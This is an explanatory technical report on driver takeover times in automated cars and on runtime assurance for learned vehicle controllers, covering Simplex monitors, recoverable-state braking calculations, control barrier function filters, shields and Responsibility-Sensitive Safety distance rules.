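Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the system reaches its limits and requests a takeover. Researchers measure takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard.

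Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A few very slow drivers skew the distribution, so a time budget based on the mean would be too short for many drivers. Drivers also need time after their first action. Liang and colleagues compared takeover times with the budgets recommended in various experiments and found that the budgets allowed an average of six more seconds for understanding the situation and dealing with it. A longer budget isn't always safer, because drivers may mistake a much earlier request for a false alarm.

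*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports the same team's own experiment with 57 people in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 100 kilometres per hour and signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before a crash site, while the driver was busy with a memory task. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Results were best when drivers had five to six seconds left after taking control. But every driver had the same seven seconds, so the drivers with more time left had reacted faster. The experiment therefore does not show that giving a slow driver a few extra seconds would work equally well.

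On real roads, the danger does not end as soon as the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from partial automation. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. A standard measure of danger is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

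These figures don't show that people handled the situation worse than the automation would have, because a gap that is already closing keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, whoever applies them. The drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the automation disengaged. A driver who had been reading would be less ready to take over.

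Some cars give drivers far less warning than they had in any of these experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their steering systems. One car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert person who depends on warnings like these has almost no chance of responding in time.

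### What carries over to learned systems

Any fallback, human or mechanical, needs enough time to act. In the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers took an average of about 2.65 seconds to take over and six more to deal with the hazard. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 240 metres in that time. The radar on Uber's test car reached at most 180 metres, and its laser scanner a little over 100. A person can therefore be a reasonable fallback for a limit that the car can anticipate, such as the end of a mapped route. But if the software misclassified a pedestrian, the car would have to detect its own mistake while the pedestrian was still beyond the range of its sensors.

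A car that alerts its driver when it needs help also needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which some drivers were allowed to sleep. The car raised the driver's seat, sounded warnings for 30 seconds and then came to a standstill. The long warning gave a sleeping driver time to respond, but the car did not need a response to stop.

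Automatic monitors also have workload limits, although for different reasons than people do. Heavy traffic makes a takeover harder for a person, while a crowded scene can take a computer longer to process. Engineers can measure how processing time grows with the number of nearby objects and have the monitor slow the car before its commands start arriving late. People also need limits on their other duties. About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, so the operator had to record unusual events as well as watch the road. Remote helpers can also become overloaded if they look after too many cars.

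The comparison is most useful as an argument for choosing a monitor whose weaknesses differ from those of the driver or system it watches. A camera can watch a driver without getting bored. A person can notice a pedestrian that a network misses because of gaps in its training, while a second copy of the network would miss the same pedestrian.

Uber's car already had a better candidate for a safety monitor in Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which used its own radar and camera. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per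 hour.

The manufacturer ran the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at close to 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, obtained a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking switched on. By then it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

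## When should a monitor hand control to a backup?

Uber left Volvo's automatic braking off partly because the car had no rule for choosing between two systems that could both command the brakes. Any vehicle with a learned controller and a separate fallback needs such a rule. The best-known rule comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Under this rule, an unverified controller can drive as long as a simpler one could still take over and keep the vehicle safe.

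### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex began as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without shutting it down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose manager turned down a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control program had halted production. The usual safeguard was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. But identical copies share every bug, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a new bug can bring down the whole system.

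Sha and colleagues ran different controllers side by side and judged them by their effect on the machine. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps moving its base. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control program while it ran, and the researchers claimed that this could never make the balancing worse. They didn't report how many attempts were made, so the demonstration isn't a measurement.

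A Simplex system has three parts. The advanced controller, here the learned one, normally drives. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, though it may be slow or clumsy. The monitor is a decision rule that determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes, and engineers verify it too.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

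Steering commands are harder to check because there is often no single right answer. Simplex instead checks where a command would take the vehicle. It allows the command if the backup could still control the vehicle safely from there, even if nobody can tell whether the command was a good one.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's control laws, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. Sha says the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

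Researchers still build on the Simplex design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose neural networks.

### The last moment to switch

A state is recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the vehicle safe from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the set of recoverable states by two properties: it contains no unsafe states, and if the backup is in control in any of its states, the vehicle's next state is also in the set. Because the second property applies again at every step, the vehicle stays safe for as long as the backup is in control.

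A monitor must hand over control while the system can still recover, with enough time left for the monitor's own delays. If it switches only once danger is visible, it will often be too late, because a system can be beyond recovery before any harm occurs. A car, for example, may be undamaged but too close to a wall to stop. Phan and colleagues give the example of an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a diabetic patient. Its backup can switch off the pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered, so a dangerous drop in blood sugar may be unavoidable even while the patient's level is still normal.

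Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stopped obstacle, and the backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Half a second passes between the monitor's last approval and full braking, including the wait for the next check, the calculation and the brakes' response time. The learned controller may do anything during that half second, so the monitor has to allow for the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

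Let v be the speed, T the delay, a the strongest possible acceleration and b the braking deceleration. During the delay, the car travels vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT. Braking from a speed u takes u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, which gives a braking distance of u²/2b. The smallest recoverable gap is therefore

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

In the example, the car travels 10.25 metres during the delay and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 36.75 metres to stop, for a total of 47 metres. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance doubles and the total rises to about 84 metres. When the car is 47 metres from the obstacle, it is still more than two seconds from hitting it, and a passenger might see nothing wrong.

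| Speed (metres per second) | Switching gap on a dry road (metres) | Switching gap on a wet road (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 47 | 84 |
| 30 | 95 | 175 |

A monitor that assumed a constant speed during the delay would switch at about 43 metres. If the controller accelerated instead, the car would hit the obstacle at 6.6 metres per second. The car would need more distance than the monitor allowed, mostly because it would start braking at a higher speed.

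Using the wet-road figure all the time would be cautious, but on dry roads the monitor would switch at nearly twice the necessary distance and interrupt many harmless approaches.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide whether the next command would take the vehicle out of the recoverable set. The monitor can shrink the set by the furthest the vehicle could move in one step, and switch as soon as it leaves the smaller set. It can simulate the actual command for one step. If the outcome is uncertain, it can calculate every state the vehicle might reach and switch if any is outside the set. The braking formula works like the first method because it assumes the worst possible command. If the actual command would only hold the vehicle's speed until the next check, a monitor that simulated it could wait until 43 metres to switch.

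### Checking an escape route at every step

Traditional Simplex needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance. For vehicles with simple linear dynamics, they can calculate one. For most others there is no direct method, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their version allows both controllers to be wrong and makes the monitor do more of the work. Each control cycle has four steps:

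1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup builds an escape sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere the vehicle can stay, such as a stop at the side of the road.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout, and could repeat the final command forever, the monitor stores this sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
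4. The vehicle carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command from the list. If only one command is left, the vehicle repeats it.

The same car is now 60 metres from the obstacle, with a cycle of half a second and brakes that respond at once. The controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After that step, the car would be travelling at 21 metres per second with 49.75 metres left, and it would need 36.75 metres to stop. The monitor accepts the command and stores the plan to brake afterwards. The controller then proposes to accelerate again. The car would reach 22 metres per second with 39 metres left but would need just over 40 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. The car starts braking under the stored plan, which would stop it 13 metres short of the obstacle.

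If the vehicle starts with a safe sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, the vehicle always has a safe one. The backup doesn't have to be reliable, because if it produces an unsafe sequence, the vehicle keeps the safe one it already has.

A monitor that rejected every new command would satisfy this proof but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave an escape, the backup always finds it, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

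The researchers tested the method in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots crossed a circle using controllers the researchers had deliberately weakened. With seven robots, the backup at one point proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots avoided a collision by following the stored plan. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed commands 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

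In the second set, groups of simulated F-16 fighter jets flew towards the centre of a circle. The main controller flew each jet straight across, and the backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks were meant for pairs of aircraft. When they handled three jets without the new monitor, two came within 175 feet of each other. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, and with it the three jets stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. In the test with 15 jets, two collided without the monitor, but all stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart with it.

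On their own, the networks safely kept four jets at least 5,342 feet apart. The monitor let the jets come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly closer to their intended routes.

These results show that the method can produce useful flights from two unreliable controllers. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the monitor made its predictions with the same model that simulated the world. Computing time could also be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated each jet about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating a minute of flight for 15 jets, one after another, would take it about 16 seconds, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If a check runs out of time, the stored plan keeps the aircraft safe, but the monitor then overrides the main controller more often than necessary.

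### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex kept the advanced controller disabled after a dangerous command until a person re-enabled it. That would leave a driverless taxi on its backup for the rest of the trip. Returning control too quickly, however, would make the car in the braking example lurch between accelerating and braking all the way to the obstacle. After half a second of braking, the car is travelling at 18 metres per second with 40 metres left. If the controller again proposes to accelerate, the monitor accepts, because the car could still stop with 0.7 metres to spare.

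*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses two nested regions to decide when to switch controllers. The monitor switches to the backup when the vehicle might leave the larger, safe region. The backup must then bring the vehicle into a smaller, "safer" region before the learned controller can resume. As Phan and colleagues describe this condition, the vehicle would stay safe for two more time steps whatever the controller does.

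Desai and colleagues used SOTER, a programming framework, to build a drone that patrols a city. Without a monitor, a widely used autopilot overshot its turns at high speed and flew into areas occupied by obstacles. The researchers report that the monitored drone stayed safe in simulation and in real flights, even with untrusted controllers and deliberately inserted bugs. They gave the route planner, the flight controller and the battery separate monitors, so that each backup had a small job that engineers could verify. But the obstacles were stationary and already on the map, the model didn't include wind, and the researchers trusted the drone's estimate of its position.

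Monitors can also conflict. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version for common robot software, gives priority to collision avoidance, then to staying inside a boundary, then to recharging. Programmers had to choose this order by hand. They could also make the monitor check further ahead along the route, which kept a simulated drone further from the walls.

Phan and colleagues combined a monitor and backup with retraining of the neural network. One of their tests used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and 32 distance sensors. At top speed, the monitor switches to the backup if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a clear direction and drives it away. The neural network regains control once there are no obstacles within 0.81 metres. The difference between the two distances prevents constant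 switching.

While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator calculates where each one would have led, and the training program heavily penalises any that would have put the rover in an unrecoverable state. In 10,000 runs from random starting positions, the backup had to step in during 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates.

They then tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it reached the target 865 times and gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs. After retraining, it reached the target 970 times and gave such a command in 8 runs. Three million extra samples of the original training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the rover may have partly learned that particular course. It also still needed the monitor because of the 8 runs with unrecoverable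 commands.

The researchers deliberately undertrained the network for the artificial pancreas. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

A monitor can also make training worse. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the backup. Networks that learned from the replacements later gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those that learned from their own bad commands, with a penalty attached, gave none. A network may come to depend on the monitor if its training leaves out the consequences of its mistakes.

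The Simplex guarantee holds for any controller, so it still applies after a controller is retrained in service. But retraining weakens the evidence from earlier driving, as any software update does.

Keeping the backup in control longer reduces performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a learned path-following controller that engineers later ran on a Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. In the evaluation, Simplex kept the robot within 0.9 metres of its path as planned, but lowered its average speed. To switch back safely, the system used a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, so the backup stayed in control for long periods.

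### Predicting every reachable state in time

The braking formula works because the car moves along a line towards one obstacle. A vehicle that can also steer, on an uneven road or in wind, could end up in many different places and at different speeds. Engineers therefore calculate its reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after a given time. The computer encloses these states in simple shapes such as boxes. The shapes are always slightly too large, which is safe, but the excess builds up over time and makes the monitor switch to the backup too early.

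These calculations can be fast. When Mehmood and colleagues repeated the test with seven robots and allowed for uncertainty in the robots' positions and speeds, a laptop calculated the reachable states in about 1.5 milliseconds. When they instead added random disturbances at every step, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applied the approach to small-scale F1/10 racing cars. The monitor had 25 milliseconds to calculate where the car could go in the next second. The researchers mainly wanted to test the switching rule and did not verify the backup controller, so the experiment doesn't establish a full Simplex guarantee. Checking for collisions over one second would also not be enough for a full-size car that needs more than three seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. Its monitor would also have to check that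 the car was still recoverable at the end of that second.

Another approach is to do most of the verification in advance. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that the backup is correct. Their system first proves that the backup is safe in a limited set of states. When the learned controller's command would take the vehicle outside that set, the system tries to prove that the backup is also safe in the new states, and adds them if it succeeds. If the proof fails, the system can search for a short series of commands that would return the vehicle to the set, and add those commands to the backup.

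The researchers tested this on simulations of two Formula One circuits. On a desktop computer, the initial proof took about 20 minutes, each new proof less than a second, and the ordinary switching test about 10 milliseconds. The first lap required many new proofs, but the number then settled at around 40 per lap. Repairing the backup was much slower, and simulating ten laps with repairs took 4 hours for one circuit and 18 for the other. The researchers therefore recommend making repairs before the vehicle is in use.

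Even a proof that takes most of a second is slow for a car, which travels almost 20 metres in that time at 20 metres per second. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the backup can drive while the proof runs. Their simulated car could also change speed instantly, so their model leaves out the hardest part of braking. A car with real brakes would need a larger model, which would probably make the proofs slower.

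The backup's abilities determine how large the recoverable set can be. A backup that can swerve around an obstacle could take over later than one that can only brake, although it would be harder to verify. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing methods for designing backups do not try to make the safe operating region as large as possible and set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

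### Keeping the controller from blocking the switch

A correct switching rule is useless if the learned controller can block it. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate.

The simplest way to prevent blocking is to send every command through the monitor. Sha and colleagues made their safety unit responsible for the application software's outside communications so that the unit could lock that software in a safe state. If a learned controller had its own connection to the steering motor, it could keep steering after the monitor had switched to the backup. The controller also shouldn't be able to change the monitor's thresholds or switch the monitor off. A retraining program should have access only to the network.

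A faulty controller that shares a computer with the monitor might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up all the processor's time. Sha and colleagues gave each module its own protected memory, and suggested giving the safety unit a higher priority or measuring how much processor time the other programs used. These measures depend on the operating system, which can itself crash. Sha therefore proposes putting the verified part on an FPGA, a separate chip whose circuits engineers can configure directly, so that it needs no operating system.

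Mehmood and colleagues also recommend dedicated hardware for the unverified controllers. In their design, the monitor waits only a fixed time for a controller before using a default sequence, so a controller stuck in an endless loop cannot delay the vehicle indefinitely.

Sha and colleagues went further by using three computers. One controlled the machine while the other two watched it, and if both watchers judged that the controlling computer had broken the safety rules, they replaced it. The researchers proved that the replacement would happen within twice the longest sampling period of the three computers. In their demonstration, even someone with full administrator access to one computer could not make the control worse.

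Engineers have to include any such delay in T. An extra tenth of a second in the braking example moves the switching point from 47 metres to almost 50.

### What the guarantee assumes

A Simplex guarantee holds for any behaviour by the learned controller, but it depends on several facts about the vehicle and its surroundings. First, the model of the vehicle must be correct. Worn brakes, a heavy load or a damaged tyre can make the monitor switch too late, as can an unexpectedly wet road. The monitor can allow for this by using the weakest plausible braking in its calculations, but it will then intervene earlier.

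The monitor also depends on accurate measurements of the vehicle's position and speed. If the car's speed sensor reads 19 metres per second when the true speed is 20, the monitor will switch about 4 metres too late, and the car may hit the obstacle at almost 7 metres per second. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but no fixed margin helps if the perception system misses the obstacle altogether.

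The monitor also relies on other road users behaving within limits. Suppose the obstacle is a car ahead, also travelling at 20 metres per second. If it can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, it needs at least 33 metres to stop, and the car behind needs a gap of 14 metres. If it can brake at 9, it can stop in 22 metres, and the car behind needs a gap of 25. The monitor has to calculate the gap from one of these limits before it can measure how hard the other driver brakes.

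Pedestrians are harder to allow for because they can appear inside the recoverable gap. If someone might step out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the formula limits the car to about 12 metres per second. If the monitor's model leaves out such people, the monitor will allow the car to go faster, and the backup may have no safe option by the time the person is detected. But allowing for someone behind every parked vehicle will make the car very slow.

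Finally, the backup has to work when the monitor switches to it. Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified backup program, but the brakes still have to carry out the stored commands, and the vehicle has to end up in a safe state. Stopping in a traffic lane, for example, may not be safe.

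## Can a monitor correct a command instead of taking over?

A Simplex monitor hands the car to the backup controller even if the learned controller's last command was only slightly too fast. A safety filter makes a smaller correction. At each step, it carries out the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that would keep the car safe, so a proposal that is already safe goes through unchanged.

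### Switching and optimising

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count Simplex as a filter too, and distinguish switching filters from optimising ones. A switching filter chooses between the learned controller's command and the backup's, while an optimising filter can choose any command the vehicle can carry out. If the learned controller proposes a command p, the optimising filter looks for the safe command u that minimises ‖u − p‖², the squared distance between the two commands.

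For a car that only brakes and accelerates, that distance is the difference between two accelerations. If the car can also steer, an engineer has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as one metre per second squared of braking. That decision affects whether the car tends to brake or swerve.

Switching can cause lurching, which wears out motors and brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. An optimising filter usually intervenes more smoothly, but it needs more computing power and a formula for how each command would change the safety margin. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds on a vehicle accelerating towards a wall. The switching filters went from full acceleration to full braking, while the optimising filters reduced the acceleration gradually and kept slightly further from the limit.

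### How fast the margin may shrink

The usual way to build an optimising filter is with a control barrier function. This is a measure of the safety margin, combined with a rule about how fast the margin may shrink. For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, a suitable margin is the gap minus the braking distance:

h = gap − v²/2b

Here v is the speed and b the strongest braking available. If h is positive, the car can still stop in time. If h is zero, it has to brake as hard as it can from that moment on. The rule is

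rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a number the engineer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, a car with a margin of 40 metres may use it up at 20 metres per second, and a car with a margin of 4 metres at only 2 metres per second. At zero the margin may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

To turn this into a limit on the controller, let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks at v metres per second, and the braking distance grows at vu/b metres per second. The margin therefore changes at −v − vu/b. Putting this into the rule and dividing by v gives

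u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and has a filter with α = 0.5. The learned controller sends the filter a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

| Gap (metres) | Margin h (metres) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 4 | Accelerate at 1 |
| 80 | 46.7 | 1 | Accelerate at 1 |
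| 60 | 26.7 | −2 | Brake at 2 |
| 40 | 6.7 | −5 | Brake at 5 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6 | Brake at 6 |

Each row assumes that the car reaches that gap still moving at 20 metres per second. In practice the filter would already have slowed it. If the filter starts to act at 60 metres and the controller keeps proposing to accelerate, the braking builds from 2 to about 4.2 metres per second squared and then eases off, so the car never needs its full braking power. The car would keep creeping closer to the obstacle, so an engineer would subtract a few metres from the gap to leave some space. The calculation also assumes that the brakes respond at once, and a real filter must allow for their delay.

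A larger α makes the filter act later and more harshly. With α = 2, the controller could keep accelerating at 1 metre per second squared until the gap was 45 metres.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. Obeying the limit must keep the vehicle in a recoverable state, and every recoverable state must have at least one command that obeys the limit. The braking example meets both, because the filter never requires more than full braking while the margin is positive or zero. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty with this method is finding a large set of states that meets the second condition.

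If the margin were the gap alone, the rule could not limit the controller's commands. Acceleration changes the car's speed first and the gap only afterwards, so at any instant the gap shrinks at the same rate whatever the controller commands.

Making the smallest correction at every step can also leave a vehicle stuck. For example, a robot might be heading for a charger directly behind a round pillar. As it approaches, the filter removes more and more of its forward motion. Because the controller never commands any motion to the left or right, the robot stops safely in front of the pillar and never reaches the charger.

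Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list such unwanted resting points, endless loops and paths that run off without limit as side effects of these filters. Their method adjusts the controller and the filter together, which in numerical experiments could remove the resting points that had trapped the vehicle. But it covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which excludes neural networks that drive cars.

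### Shields for discrete choices

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "change lane", "slow down" or "keep going". There may be no meaningful halfway point between two of these choices, so the monitor permits some actions and blocks the others. Researchers call such a monitor a shield.

Engineers need a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to build a shield. A program treats safety as a game in which the vehicle picks an action and the surroundings respond in the worst way the model allows. It starts with all the states that are not accidents and repeatedly discards any state from which every action could lead to an accident or an already discarded state, until there are no more to remove. The shield allows any action that is certain to keep the vehicle in the remaining states.

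Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one square per step, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then it moves. It is now travelling at two squares per step with five empty squares ahead. If it speeds up to three, it will have two empty squares left. Even if it then slows to two and then to one, it will use up those two squares on the next step and hit the wall on the one after. The shield therefore blocks "speed up" but allows the other two choices.

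*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, so the controller still decides among the safe ones. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, which suits a controller that engineers cannot alter.

In unpredictable surroundings, there may be no completely safe action. A probabilistic shield calculates each action's chance of staying safe and blocks any action whose chance is below a threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 99%, could block every action in a bad situation. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available, so the safest action is always allowed, even if it is dangerous.

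The computation a shield requires also grows quickly with the number of nearby cars. If one car can be in 1,000 different states, three cars can be in a billion combinations, and a shield computed in advance needs an answer for each. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that analyses only the next few steps while the vehicle is operating. It has no guaranteed time limit, so they recommend it for settings where the controller can safely wait for an answer, which a car in traffic usually can't do. Another group limited how far ahead its shields looked and applied them to Atari video games, covering 43 safety properties in 31 games. This produced the safest game-playing software of its kind at the time, but games have exact rules, unlike traffic.

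### A safe distance from a moving car

A monitor that treated every car ahead as a stopped obstacle would leave enormous gaps on a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a less cautious rule at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns five common-sense principles into mathematics, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

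d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v, the speed of the car behind
- T, its response time, before it starts to brake
- a, its strongest acceleration during that time
- b, the weakest braking it will apply afterwards
- w, the speed of the car ahead
- B, the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake

The first three parts of the formula give the switching distance for a stopped obstacle. The last part subtracts the distance the car ahead travels while braking.

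*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) works through cases in which both cars travel at 25 metres per second. The car behind takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 g in that time, where 1 g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 0.6 g, while the car ahead brakes at 1 g. The car behind covers 12.9 metres before braking and 59.5 metres while braking, and the car ahead covers 31.9 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.5 metres.

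When the gap falls below d, the car behind must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time it may do anything within the acceleration limit, but after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards.

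Engineers can use the rule in either kind of filter. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses it in Simplex, where the proper response is the backup and the safe distance determines when to switch to it. The original paper calculates a limit on the vehicle's acceleration for each nearby car and applies the strictest one.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that proper responses can be uncomfortable for passengers and increase fuel consumption. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up to the original RSS paper, replaces sudden braking with a smoother braking pattern. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends RSS to driving services that run outside the vehicle. A slow connection would lengthen the response time, and in Koopman and colleagues' example an extra tenth of a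 second adds about 4 metres to the safe distance.

### What the distance rule takes for granted

B is an assumption, like the braking limit that a switching monitor needs for a car ahead. If an engineer sets B at 0.7 g, the safe distance in the example falls from 40.5 metres to 26.9. If the car ahead then brakes at 1 g, the car behind still hits it at nearly 13 metres per second despite following the rule.

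Setting B very high would avoid this, but the safe distance would then be 72.4 metres, enough to stop in time even if the car ahead stopped instantly. Other drivers would constantly pull into a gap that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose reasonable values. This would settle who is at fault after a crash, but it wouldn't prevent a car with unusually good brakes from braking harder than the chosen limit.

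How hard the following car can brake is also uncertain. If it might be on ice, with braking as weak as 0.05 g, while the car ahead is on good pavement, the safe distance grows to about 695 metres. Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel supported, suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat highway and icy hill, each with its own braking limits. The proof then holds within each region as long as the car correctly identifies which one it is in, which it could fail to do if its sensors missed a patch of ice.

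They also found that the original formula can give too short a distance when the car behind has the stronger brakes. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, but the car behind can brake at 1 g and the car ahead at only 0.5 g. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car behind needs less room to stop. But the car behind is still accelerating during its half-second response time while the car ahead slows down, so the two would collide before either stopped. The corrected distance is about 2.6 metres. The original proof did not cover this case because it assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes.

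Other drivers can break the assumptions at any time by cutting in too close, or by swerving out of the lane and revealing a stopped car. A boulder falling onto the road can stop the car ahead faster than any brakes could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot protect itself from everyone around it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, and prove that no accidents would happen if all road users followed the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules at all times, but still finds the rules useful for working out who was responsible for a crash.

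RSS therefore gives a conditional guarantee about blame, which is narrower than a bound on accidents. *Vision Zero* estimated that a version for human drivers would prevent at least 99% of accidents, but this assumed that the system would fail in less than 1% of dangerous situations. The paper offered the 1% figure as a reasonable estimate.

### Commands that are safe but spoil the trip

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still drive into a closed road or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests whether a monitor can catch such mistakes. The researchers gave a simulated car a list of checkpoints, a destination, restricted zones and limited fuel. They then inserted faults into its high-level commands that made it, for example, skip a checkpoint or head into a restricted zone.

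With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its trips. The rate was the same with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, which detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor predicted several steps ahead whether each command would leave the trip safe and possible to complete. With it, success rose to 73% over 108 runs, and entries into restricted zones fell by about half. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, the commands came from a neural network that other researchers had trained for highway driving, and success rose from 28% to 75%.

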